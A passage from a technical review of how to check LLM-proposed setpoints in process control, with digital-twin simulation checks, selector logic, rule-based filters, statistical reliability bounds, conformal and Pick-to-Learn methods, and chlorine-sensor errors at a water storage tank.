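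Decisions at this level also suit a language model better. After a fault, for example, somebody has to choose between cutting production and demanding more cooling, and the choice can depend on manuals, alarms and past incidents. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends language models for such trade-offs but advises against them where fixed rules already cover the possible faults or the plant changes within milliseconds.

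Proving something directly about such a model is impractical because the model is so large and there is no precise specification. One of the models in Rosenthal's study has 120 billion parameters, about 870 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The study's main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes out its reasoning before it answers and picks its words partly at random, so the same plant state can lead to different setpoints.

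The language model's own reasoning cannot replace a check. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's temperature forecast for a heater with the heater's equations. The equations gave a rise of 0.5 K between 3 s and 30 s, but the model predicted 3.7 K. It had left out heat losses in some of its calculations.

### Simulating a proposal before the plant receives it

Rosenthal's column separates a mixture of two substances. The top product should contain 99% of the lighter one and the bottom product only 1%. Every five minutes, software puts the latest measurements into a prompt, and the language model returns a purity target for each product with a short explanation. The proposal then goes through these steps:

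1. Simple rules check it, for instance that the top target exceeds the bottom one. The model has up to two chances to correct a mistake.
2. The software copies the present state of the plant into a digital twin.
3. The twin simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets. The regulatory layer runs as usual, and the feed stays as it was at the moment of copying.
4. The software compares the simulated course with nine limits on product purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators.
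5. If the course stays within all nine, the targets go to the regulatory layer. Otherwise the last accepted targets remain in force, and a log records which limit failed and by how much.

A simulation that crashes counts as a violation. If the first proposal fails, the run ends because there is no earlier target to fall back on. The check contains no learned component, so anyone with the twin and the list of limits can reproduce its decisions.

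### Results on the distillation column

Rosenthal compared four configurations: conventional loops with fixed setpoints, a linear MPC, that MPC with setpoints proposed by the language model, and the same combination with the check. The main comparison, between the MPC alone and the MPC with the unchecked language model, covered 16 operating points away from the design conditions. The figures are the 95th percentile of accumulated purity error across runs.

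| Task | Linear MPC | Language model above the MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specified purity from an unfavourable start | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Hold it when the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 |

Allowing for sampling error, the language model's error was at most 0.36 times the MPC's in the first task and up to 16 times in the second.

The language model's advantage in the first task is less certain than its disadvantage in the second. The study did not test nonlinear MPC, which might have performed better far from the design conditions. About 416 of the 800 DeepSeek runs in the first task failed, as did 767 of 800 with a second language model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. The disadvantage in the second task appeared with both models, although Nemotron's error was only about 1.7 to 2 times the MPC's.

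Much of DeepSeek's poor performance came from misinterpreting the prompt, which told it to minimise the accumulated error without defining that error. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, the model treated the disturbed state as the new target in six of ten runs. As the bottom product became less pure, the model relaxed its target to match, which made the product less pure still. In one run without the check, the lighter substance was heading for 69% of the bottom product instead of 1%.

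The check stopped the drift just inside the 3% limit. It cut the error in the worst run from 11.46 to 0.774 and the median from 6.40 to 0.486. At a second operating point with the same problem, the worst error fell from 9.48 to 0.604. But the MPC alone has an error of about 0.38 on this task, so the plant would have done better without the language model. The check did not bring the column back to its specification within the hour, because the last accepted target had already drifted by the time the check intervened.

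Rosenthal then added one clarifying instruction to the prompt. The drift disappeared in all ten repeated runs, and the worst error fell to 0.126. The instruction worked better than the check, but after only ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. The instruction also addresses only this one misunderstanding, while the check limits the damage from others too.

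### A target that lies on a limit

In a larger test at four operating points, the check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these blocks, 534 had little to do with the language model. The limits allowed a top purity between 97% and 99%, and the target was set exactly at the upper limit. After many feed changes, the MPC let the purity settle 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the target, so the forecast exceeded the upper limit even if the model had proposed the correct target.

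Of the 590 blocks, 318 replaced a harmful proposal, 221 replaced the correct target with the same target, and 51 ended the run because there was no earlier target. Fifty of those 51 occurred at the operating point where the language model had behaved best without the check. All 50 runs there ended at the first proposal, so the check made that operating point unusable.

At the design conditions, the check blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run of three scenarios. From the second decision onwards, the column therefore ran on fixed targets and the language model had no influence. This lowered the error or left it unchanged. After a 20% drop in the feed, for instance, the median error was 0.061 with the check and 0.198 without it.

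Rosenthal suggests moving the target inside the limits by slightly more than the regulatory layer's overshoot, but has not tested this. For the column, less than a tenth of a percentage point should be enough. The storage tank would need the same precaution. Its minimum level for disinfection at peak demand is 2.25 m. If its operators set that as the target and the level loop sometimes dipped 1 cm below it, a simulation check would reject the target itself. A target of 2.3 m would avoid this.

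### What the forecast misses

Rosenthal worked alone and on a single simulated column, and the twin used the same equations as the plant. The check blocked every proposal whose forecast broke a limit, but this shows only that the software acted on its own forecasts, as Rosenthal acknowledges, and not that the forecasts would be right for a real column.

Even with a perfect plant model, the check gives no worst-case guarantee, because the simulation holds the disturbance constant. Suppose a language model sets the storage tank's inflow every five minutes. The level is 2.6 m, and inflow and demand are both 0.02 m³/s. The forecast shows a steady level, so the check accepts the inflow. Then demand jumps to 0.05 m³/s, and the level falls by 1.8 cm a minute. Five minutes later, the language model proposes 0.02 m³/s again. The forecast now ends at 1.97 m, below the 2.25 m minimum, so the check blocks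 the proposal and substitutes the last accepted inflow, which is also 0.02 m³/s. If the language model keeps proposing 0.02 m³/s, the town gets under-treated water about 19 minutes after the jump.

A check that assumed peak demand throughout would have rejected 0.02 m³/s at the start. It would also need a better substitute for a rejected setpoint than an old one, which may suit only the conditions in which the check accepted it. The tank's backup controller would instead open the inlet fully. Unlike a predictive safety filter, Rosenthal's check also doesn't require every forecast to end in a safe region.

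Harm can also develop after the forecast ends. In three of the 20 fault scenarios that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated on their acetone plant, the plant did not trip until about three hours after the fault if nobody intervened. A 30-minute forecast made soon after the fault would end before the trip. But a longer forecast gives the twin's errors more time to grow. If the storage tank's twin underestimates demand by 0.005 m³/s, the level it predicts is 9 cm too high after 30 minutes and 54 cm too high after three hours.

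Some harm comes from a series of proposals that are each acceptable. During the drift in the distillation column, the model's early proposals passed all nine limits because each forecast assumed that the targets would not change again. On the acetone plant, an unchecked agent responded to a failing hydrogen vent by repeatedly cutting production and changing the pressure setpoint. The reflux drum slowly ran low, and the plant tripped at 237 minutes, after the vent had recovered. A version of the agent that tested its proposals on a twin kept the plant running in the same scenario.

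### Priority rules and other checks without a twin

Some checks need no forecast. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, give each control loop its own language-model agent and resolve conflicts between the agents with selectors, a standard device in process control. A MAX selector passes on the larger of two commands and a MIN selector the smaller. In the storage tank, such a scheme could be

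$$u = \min\big(u_{\text{overflow}},\ \max(u_{\text{CT}},\ u_{\text{AI}})\big)$$

where $u_{\text{CT}}$ is the least inflow that keeps enough water for disinfection and $u_{\text{overflow}}$ is the most that avoids an overflow. If the two conflict, the overflow limit always wins, because its selector acts last.

With fixed rules, the order of priority therefore holds whatever the language models write, but their numbers can still be wrong. If the agent responsible for overflow permitted 0.08 m³/s at a level of 3.99 m, the selector would pass it on and the tank could overflow within a minute. Using a conventional formula for the most important limits would remove this weakness, and language models could still handle the rest. Nogueira and Skogestad tested their design on a four-day simulation of a dairy barn's ventilation, with a 7-billion-parameter model making decisions every five minutes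 on a consumer graphics card. They also tried a slower version in which the language model Claude coordinated the agents.

Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, checks language models' proposals against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. The software confirms that the equipment exists, that it can carry out the command, and that the command is consistent with the position the equipment takes when it fails. It also traces the effects downstream and applies a list of forbidden actions. The language models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The check caught all of these, as well as 43 bad proposals that Schall wrote to test it, but these results cover only the kinds of error that the rules describe.

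The simplest check is whether each command falls within a permitted range. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) applies this check to a language model that sets dampers, a valve and a fan in a simulated building, and notes that passing it guarantees neither comfort nor adequate ventilation.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, used a stricter set of rules on real equipment, a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The language models could change only approved setpoints, within each setpoint's range, and were subject to a maximum step size, an hourly limit, a limit on the total change and a waiting time. The software also checked whether a person had recently changed something. In 12 of 14 live runs, the language models brought the controlled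 quantity into its target band. A limit on the total change is a useful addition to a simulation check because it stops a target from drifting away in small steps that each look harmless.

### Five checks on the acetone plant

Vyas and Mercangöz have tested several kinds of check on the same plant. In their 2025 design, a rejected proposal goes back to the language model with the reason for the rejection. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, a cautious fallback controller or a human operator takes over. The 2026 software allows four attempts per decision. If none of the proposals fully restores normal operation, the software applies the best one, provided that the twin forecasts a better outcome than for doing nothing.

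They compared this with four alternatives: no check, a second call to the same language model as a judge, written rules, and the rules combined with a 30-minute forecast. The rules require evidence from the plant's records, authority for the action and the correct procedure, but do not predict the action's effect. Without any agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows how many did so with each option.

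| Language model | No check | Judge | Twin | Rules | Rules and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The twin made a clear difference when the agent could intervene every five minutes and had more opportunities to do harm. When the agent acted only after new events, the twin hardly changed the number of stops, even though it was an exact copy of the plant. The available actions probably could not have prevented some of the remaining stops, particularly those after a loss of condenser cooling.

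The rules helped Llama, the smallest model, most. In four scenarios with a failed pump, it did nothing when there was no check, but with the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. This may be partly because the form the rules require guides the model towards a concrete action. In a separate test, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals.

More information did not reliably improve the proposals. In several additional trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing more reflux, which draws liquid from the reflux drum, while the drum was running empty. Both models' prompts included the drum's level.

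In the event-driven runs with GPT-5 nano, the rules took 28 s per decision and the twin took 118 s, most of it spent on simulation. A plant that uses a slow check needs a fallback for when the check does not finish in time. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the safety system takes over if the agents find no safe plan in time. At a waterworks, the backup controller would have to take over.

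## What simulation and operating records can show

Many of the results so far come from failure-free runs on a simulated column, a robot or a test rig. Engineers can calculate how strong a safety claim such a record supports, which depends mainly on the record's length. Showing that failures are rare requires a very long record.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a controller fails in each of $n$ independent trials with the same probability $p$. It then gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Engineers usually rule out any $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

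$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since $\ln 20 \approx 3$. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. This is why 70 interventions without a violation left room for a 4% failure rate on the delivery robot. The 95% describes the test and not the controller: a controller with a higher failure rate would pass at most one time in 20.

The same formula works for hours of operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate each reliability level. Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the best that IEC 61511 lets a company claim for an ordinary control system, takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years. A single failure during the test would extend it to 54 years. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, takes 3,400 years.

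The storage tank's SIL 2 trip is sufficient only if the AI controller places at most 0.1 demands a year on it, and confirming that rate takes 30 years of operation without a demand.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that safety standards such as IEC 61508 encourage companies to use operating experience as evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood accept such evidence only if the failure probability stays constant, future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and staff have detected every failure. In one of their examples, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job. The operating record contains no such input and therefore no such failure. In another, developers had tried to make their software independent of GPS, but it malfunctioned soon after assessors jammed the signal.

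A waterworks could also easily miss failures that its sensors do not detect, such as a collapse of the tank's internal walls. When a record does not make clear what type of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the result for each possible type and keeping the least favourable one.

Consecutive decisions by the tank's controller are also not independent. They concern nearly the same level and demand, so they amount to far fewer trials than the number of decisions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if results may be correlated, a long failure-free record can even lower an assessor's confidence. One possible reason is that a system whose failures come in rare, long bursts also produces long failure-free records.

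### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft need. Suppose the software is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing until one failure occurs would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

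Developers can instead extrapolate from the fall in failures as they remove bugs, but the testing needed to reach the target may still take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after developers had removed 23 bugs. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

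Butler and Finelli's argument still holds for the targets they considered, which were failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call demonstrations of ultra-high reliability "often infeasible", and *CUBICS* (2026) describes test mileage as an impractical way to show that self-driving cars rarely cause catastrophes. A waterworks that needs a rate of only 10⁻⁵ per hour, however, would need decades of testing, which engineers have some hope of shortening.

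### Ways to shorten the test

Pooling records from many plants that run the same controller builds up operating hours faster. Together, 34 waterworks collect about 300,000 hours in a year. However, their rivers and tanks differ, and their hours are not independent because one regional flood can affect many of them on the same day.

Simulation can run much faster than real time, and Butler and Finelli accept that this helps with slow systems. If each test takes 0.1 s, testing to the aircraft target takes 1.1 million years for software that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for software that receives one a day. The tank's controller makes one decision a minute, so it makes 18 million decisions in 300,000 hours. A computer that simulates each one in a millisecond would finish the test in five hours.

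The result then applies only to the simulated world. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of flood that happens once in five years and always makes the controller fail. The real failure rate is then at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than twice the target, however many simulated hours pass without a failure.

If the engineers know about the flood, they can simulate it more often than it occurs. Suppose floods affect one day in 1,000. After 3,000 simulated flood days without a failure, the chance of failure on a flood day is below 0.1%, so floods cause at most one failure per million days. Simulating days in their natural proportions would take three million days to show this. More elaborate rare-event methods also steer the simulation towards failures and weight the results to correct for this. All these methods require knowing how often floods really occur, and safety on ordinary days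 still needs separate evidence.

Another approach is to count what engineers knew before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask assessors only for their confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. The calculation then uses the least favourable belief that fits this statement: with probability $\theta$ the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it is just above the required limit $p$. To be confident with probability $c$ that the rate is at most $p$, the assessors need a clean record of about

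$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

The table applies this with $c = 95\%$ and a goal 100 times better than the required limit. The car figures come from Zhao and colleagues and are for showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

| Confidence before the test | Self-driving car | Storage tank, 10⁻⁵ per hour |
|---|---|---|
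| None used (the 3/n rule) | 275 million miles | 34 years |
| 10% | 476 million miles | 59 years |
| 90% | 69 million miles | 8.6 years |

At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no testing, so the claim then rests entirely on the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety channels, such as the tank's backup controller, that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also note that no amount of failure-free operation can support a claim better than $\varepsilon$.

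The amount of failure-free testing needed depends heavily on how assessors express their prior beliefs. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many test demands software must handle without failure before assessors can be about 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. If assessors initially consider all failure probabilities equally likely, they need 4,602 test demands. If they specify only the probabilities of three broad ranges, taken from the same distribution, they can need 46,861.

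Retraining a car's software can cancel out the reduction in required miles. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, the new version has to drive another 19 million if assessors are 99% confident that it is no worse. If they are only 80% confident, it has to drive 170 million, more than the old version needed.

### Conformal prediction and the scenario approach

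Statistical methods can also set a safety margin. Conformal prediction does this from past errors. Suppose the waterworks wants to know how far its digital twin's forecast of the tank's level could be wrong:

1. Take 199 past forecasts that nobody used to build or tune the twin, one from each day, and record how far each missed the true level.
2. Sort the errors by size and take the 190th smallest, for example 6 cm.
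3. Allow 6 cm for the next forecast. This is enough with a probability of at least 95%.

The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when the errors are ranked by size, and 190 of those places are within the margin. It needs no formula for the errors and doesn't assume that the twin is good, but the data must be exchangeable, meaning that their probability does not depend on the order in which they arrive. That condition fails if the 199 days were all in summer and the next is during a flood, or if the AI controller has since moved the tank to levels where the twin is less accurate.

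The 95% is also an average over all days. If floods occur on 5% of days, the margin could be too small on every flood day and still be sufficient on 95% of days overall. To reach 99.9%, the waterworks would need at least 999 past forecasts.

In the scenario approach, engineers choose a design that works in every recorded case and then bound how often it will fail in new ones. Suppose they look for the lowest evening level that would have kept the tank above 2.25 m on each of 300 recorded days. The most demanding day alone determines that level. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of future days will need a higher one. The bound is looser when more days determine the design. For a convex problem with five adjustable numbers, at most five days do so, and the bound from 300 days is about 3%. The standard theory assumes that the days are independent draws from one distribution, a stricter condition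 than exchangeability.

### Pick-to-Learn

A neural controller usually depends on all its training data, so engineers cannot easily count the cases that determine it. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, solve this by controlling which data the training algorithm receives:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training list.
2. Test the controller on every record that is not on the list.
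3. If it passes all of them, stop. Otherwise add the record with the worst failure to the list, retrain and return to step 2.

If the list ends up with $k$ of the $N$ records, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the controller fails on a new case with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, where

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k} \binom{N-j}{k}\,\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}} = \frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k}$$

The formula holds for any training algorithm, and engineers do not have to reserve data for a separate test. However, its bound on the failure rate is slightly looser. If the initial controller passes all of 1,000 records, the formula gives a bound of about 0.65% at 99% confidence, while an ordinary test on 1,000 fresh records would give 0.46%.

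Paccagnan and colleagues compared the method with established methods on simulated problems. All guarantees in the table have a nominal confidence of at least 99%.

| Task | Records | Pick-to-Learn | Established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict where an oscillator ends up | 2,000 | At most 3.4% of cases outside a region of size 0.36 | About the same bound for a region of size 0.41 (conformal prediction) |
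| Keep a simple system's cost below a threshold | 128 | Fails in at most 29.4% of cases | 35.3% (PAC-Bayes) |
| Fly a drone past obstacles in gusts | 50 | Succeeds in at least 64% of cases | 38% (a model with uncertain transition probabilities) |

In the second task, the controller actually failed in 16.4% of cases. In a fourth test, Pick-to-Learn designed controllers for two uncertain systems, one of them a helicopter, using 10,000 samples for each. Once the uncertainty was large enough, a standard method found no controller that worked for all the samples, but Pick-to-Learn's controllers still performed well.

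These bounds are tighter than the alternatives but far from what a waterworks needs. A controller that fails on 3.4% of days fails about 12 days a year. The 3/n rule also applies to this method, so a bound of one failure in 100,000 days would require more than 300,000 recorded days. Disturbances within a record may be correlated, but the records must be independent of each other, so a week-long storm has to go in one record and counts as a single sample.

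### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, apply conformal methods to the decision whether a trained policy should run a plant at all. They tested their procedure on a digital twin of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", a distribution of operating conditions of which 70% are normal and 30% stressed, for example by sensor noise, delays or drift. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios. For each candidate policy, the procedure is as follows:

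1. Simulate the policy under about 150 conditions, concentrated where it seems to be on the verge of failing and where the contract makes such conditions likely.
2. Let a small neural network estimate the policy's risk $\hat p$ from the results.
3. Add a margin $q$, calculated from the network's errors on 500 other policies.
4. Approve the policy if $\hat p + q \le 5\%$ and reject it if $\hat p > 5\%$. Otherwise abstain, and let a conventional controller run the plant.

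On average over the two plants, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 alternatives. The procedure reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8% for that alternative. Without the option to abstain, the share of wrong approvals rose to 16.4%. Abstaining also requires a good fallback, and the conventional controllers scored between 11.2% and 22.3% on the same measure.

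The proven guarantee is weaker than the measured result. Under the guarantee, the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. If the procedure approved only half of the candidates, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. The formula for $q$ also implies that the procedure approves nothing if 50 or more of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe but have an estimated risk below 95%. The procedure therefore needs either mostly safe policies or a network that is almost certain that the unsafe ones are unsafe.

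The guarantee applies to a population of policies, but a waterworks installs only one. If its engineers train 50 policies and submit the one with the best score, that policy is no longer exchangeable with the calibration policies, so the 10% figure doesn't apply. Nor does it apply if the plant's conditions differ from those in the contract. With a 30% mismatch, wrong approvals rose to 19.4%.

A correctly approved policy can still fail. A policy that fails in one run out of 20 counts as safe, but because each run of the paper mill lasts eight hours, that is about one failure a week. The score that defines a failure combines limit violations with recovery time and the severity of the worst cases, so a run can pass despite some violations. Approval therefore does not establish that a particular plant stays within its limits at every moment. The procedure is better suited to screening out bad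 policies before other protection takes over.

### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly cover easy conditions. Adversarial search, also called falsification, uses an optimiser to look for failures. The optimiser varies the disturbances within their permitted ranges, simulates the plant, and keeps changing the disturbances in whatever direction brings the plant closer to a limit. For the tank, it might shift the timing of demand peaks and the chlorine concentration until the tank's water level falls below its minimum.

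If the search finds a failure, it proves that the controller can fail in the simulated plant, and developers can study the case and retrain the controller. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose demand can take ten values in each five-minute interval. An hour then has $10^{12}$ possible demand patterns, and a million simulations cover one in a million of them. The optimiser may also have settled near a moderately bad pattern and missed a worse one elsewhere.

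Engineers also cannot apply the 3/n formula to a million simulations that the optimiser chose, because it did not draw them from the plant's normal operation. Jang and colleagues therefore use their search results only to estimate a policy's risk, and calibrate the margin on new scenarios drawn from the contract.

A search that finds no violations proves that a limit holds only if it covers every case, or if engineers know enough about the plant to rule out violations in the cases it skipped. For the tank with a fixed schedule of inflows, two simulations are enough, one with no demand and one with constant peak demand, because any other demand leads to a level between the two. If an AI controller reacts to demand, the level can fall outside that range, and engineers then need the verification tools that work with whole sets of states.

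### Combining statistics with a runtime check

Some questions can be answered only with statistics, not proof, such as how often a gauge is wrong by more than 5 cm, how quickly chlorine decays in a flood, or how often a camera misjudges the particles in the water. Backup controllers and filters depend on assumptions about these figures, and operating records are the best evidence for those assumptions.

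A runtime check also makes the statistical task easier, because it divides one very rare event into several more frequent ones. The tank's target is 0.0005 overflows a year. Showing this directly would take 6,000 years without an overflow. With a backup controller and a trip, the waterworks can test three claims instead:

| Claim | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The backup has to take over at most 10 times a year | 110 days without a takeover |
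| The backup fails in at most 1% of takeovers | 300 successful takeovers |
| The trip develops at most one hidden fault a century | 300 identical trips for one year |

With yearly tests, the trip then fails on 0.5% of demands, so the expected number of overflows is at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year. The confidence that all three claims are true may be as low as 85%, so the waterworks would probably want longer records. The 300 takeovers should also resemble those the plant will need, including ones during floods and with valves that respond slowly.

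Multiplying the three figures assumes that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli show why tests cannot establish this. They consider three separately written programs that vote on every output, once a second. If each program is wrong on one input in a million and the errors are independent, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If the errors coincide, the chance can be as high as 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, errors coincided much more often than they would have if they were independent.

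Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware with separate power supplies and good isolation, but not for design errors. The waterworks therefore needs a design that justifies multiplying the failure probabilities, with a separate float switch and valve for the trip and a second gauge for the backup. If the backup reads the AI controller's gauge, 300 successful takeovers with that gauge working provide no evidence about what happens when the gauge sticks.

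## Sensor errors, wrong models and drift

Backup controllers, filters and proofs all depend on measurements and a model of the plant. If a sensor drifts or the plant stops behaving like its model, the problem may go unnoticed, because the alarm system often uses the same sensor or model.

### The assumptions behind published guarantees

From their 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more labels, 637 in all, and sorted the labels into four groups:

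| What the assumption concerns | Share of labels | Example for the storage tank |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 53.8% | The level depends only on inflow and demand |
| Surroundings, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% | Demand never exceeds 0.05 m³/s |
| Physical limits, starting states and timing | 18.7% | The inlet valve responds within 120 s |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The gauge is wrong by at most 0.05 m |

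Safety guarantees were the most common kind and depend heavily on what the sensors measure, yet the papers seldom stated how good the measurements had to be. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing. They cite an exception, a safety proof that holds only if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Most papers treated a network as another smooth function, so if a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

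The survey covers research papers, and companies may document their assumptions more fully. The researchers labelled everything by hand and may have put some assumptions about sensors under their broad label for models. They recommend that papers state limits on noise, delay and missing data, and show how the guarantee changes when those limits loosen. For the storage tank's chlorine analyser, a short calculation is enough to show this.

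### A chlorine analyser that reads too high

The tank's minimum level of 2.25 m assumes 0.8 mg/L of chlorine. Suppose the analyser reads 0.8 when the true concentration is 0.6. At peak demand, water at the minimum level then gets

$$CT = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times \frac{100 \times 2.25}{0.05 \times 60} = 22.5\ \text{mg·min/L}$$

instead of the required 30. Every monitor reports compliance, because the level is within its limits and the calculated CT is 30. A proof that the level never falls below 2.25 m would still be correct.

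An ordinary maintenance mistake could cause this error. In a standard analyser, chlorine passes through a membrane and produces a current proportional to its concentration. *Prognosis of Water Quality Sensors Using Advanced Data Analytics* (Garcia, Puig and Quevedo, 2020) explains that solids slowly build up on the membrane, so staff must clean it regularly. Suppose the analyser has lost a quarter of its sensitivity, and a technician compensates by multiplying its readings by 4/3. If a colleague later cleans the membrane but leaves the factor in place, the analyser will show 0.6 mg/L as 0.8 mg/L.

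An automatic dosing loop would then cause the shortage. After the cleaning, water with 0.8 mg/L of chlorine reads as 1.07, so the loop cuts the dose until the reading returns to 0.8 and the true concentration is 0.6. A dirty membrane makes the analyser read too low, so the loop adds too much chlorine and more by-products form.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a wider margin. If the analyser can be wrong by up to $e$, the minimum level at peak demand becomes

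$$h \ge \frac{1.8}{C_{\text{read}} - e}$$

For an error of 0.2 mg/L and a reading of 0.8 mg/L, that is 3 m. After allowing for the switching margins for delay and gauge error, the AI controller can use only 0.67 m of the tank instead of 1.42 m. If the error can exceed 0.35 mg/L, even a full tank isn't enough.

With more analysers, the waterworks can use a smaller margin. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the waterworks can't tell which. With three, it can use the middle reading, which is accurate as long as two of them work, but not if all three share an error. *A multivariate approach to amperometric free chlorine monitoring* (Franceschi, Magnaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how acidity, conductivity and temperature distort the current in such sensors, so three identical ones in the same water may all be wrong. It helps to add a different measuring principle, such as the standard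 laboratory method, in which chlorine changes the colour of a reagent. But that method needs chemicals and manual work, which makes it awkward for continuous use.

Franceschi and colleagues used 125 calibration samples to correct the readings of their own low-cost sensor for the effects of acidity and conductivity. Six devices then ran in a real network for two months with broadly stable results, which the researchers describe as semi-quantitative. The calibration covers 0.06 to 0.75 mg/L, so the storage tank's 0.8 mg/L is just outside that range.

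The waterworks can also estimate the concentration without the analyser. Suppose the dosing pump adds between 0.92 and 0.98 mg/L, and the water uses up between 0.10 and 0.20 mg/L on its way to the tank. The true concentration then lies between 0.72 and 0.88 mg/L. If a flood makes the water use up more than 0.20 mg/L, the lower bound is wrong.

Laboratory samples are accurate, but their results arrive late. If an analyser drifts by at most 0.01 mg/L a day, and staff correct it every week against a sample accurate to 0.03 mg/L, its error stays within 0.10 mg/L. A sudden fault, however, can go unnoticed for up to a week, plus the time the laboratory needs.

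The table compares these remedies at a reading of 0.8 mg/L. Where there are three analysers, it assumes that each working one is accurate to within 0.05 mg/L.

| Remedy | Lowest possible true value | Minimum level | Storage lost | Other costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for a 0.2 mg/L error | 0.60 mg/L | 3.00 m | 75 m³ | None, if the error really is no larger |
| Weekly laboratory check | 0.70 mg/L | 2.57 m | 32 m³ | Staff time, and late discovery of sudden faults |
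| Estimate from the dose | 0.72 mg/L | 2.50 m | 25 m³ | Needs a reliable range for chlorine decay |
| Middle of three analysers | 0.75 mg/L | 2.40 m | 15 m³ | Three instruments to maintain, and shared errors |

The remedies work better together. In the maintenance example, the loop has cut the dose by 0.2 mg/L, so the estimate from the dose falls to between 0.52 and 0.68 mg/L. If the analyser is accurate to 0.05 mg/L, its reading of 0.8 mg/L means the true value is between 0.75 and 0.85 mg/L. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one assumption must be false.

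### Observers and guaranteed bounds

An observer extends this idea to quantities that no sensor measures. It runs a model alongside the plant and corrects the model whenever a prediction differs from a measurement:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = f(\hat x_k, u_k) + L\,(y_k - \hat y_k)$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is the estimated state, $\hat y_k$ the predicted reading and $y_k$ the actual one. The gain $L$ determines how strongly the difference between the two readings changes the estimate. A Kalman filter calculates $L$ from the statistics of the noise.

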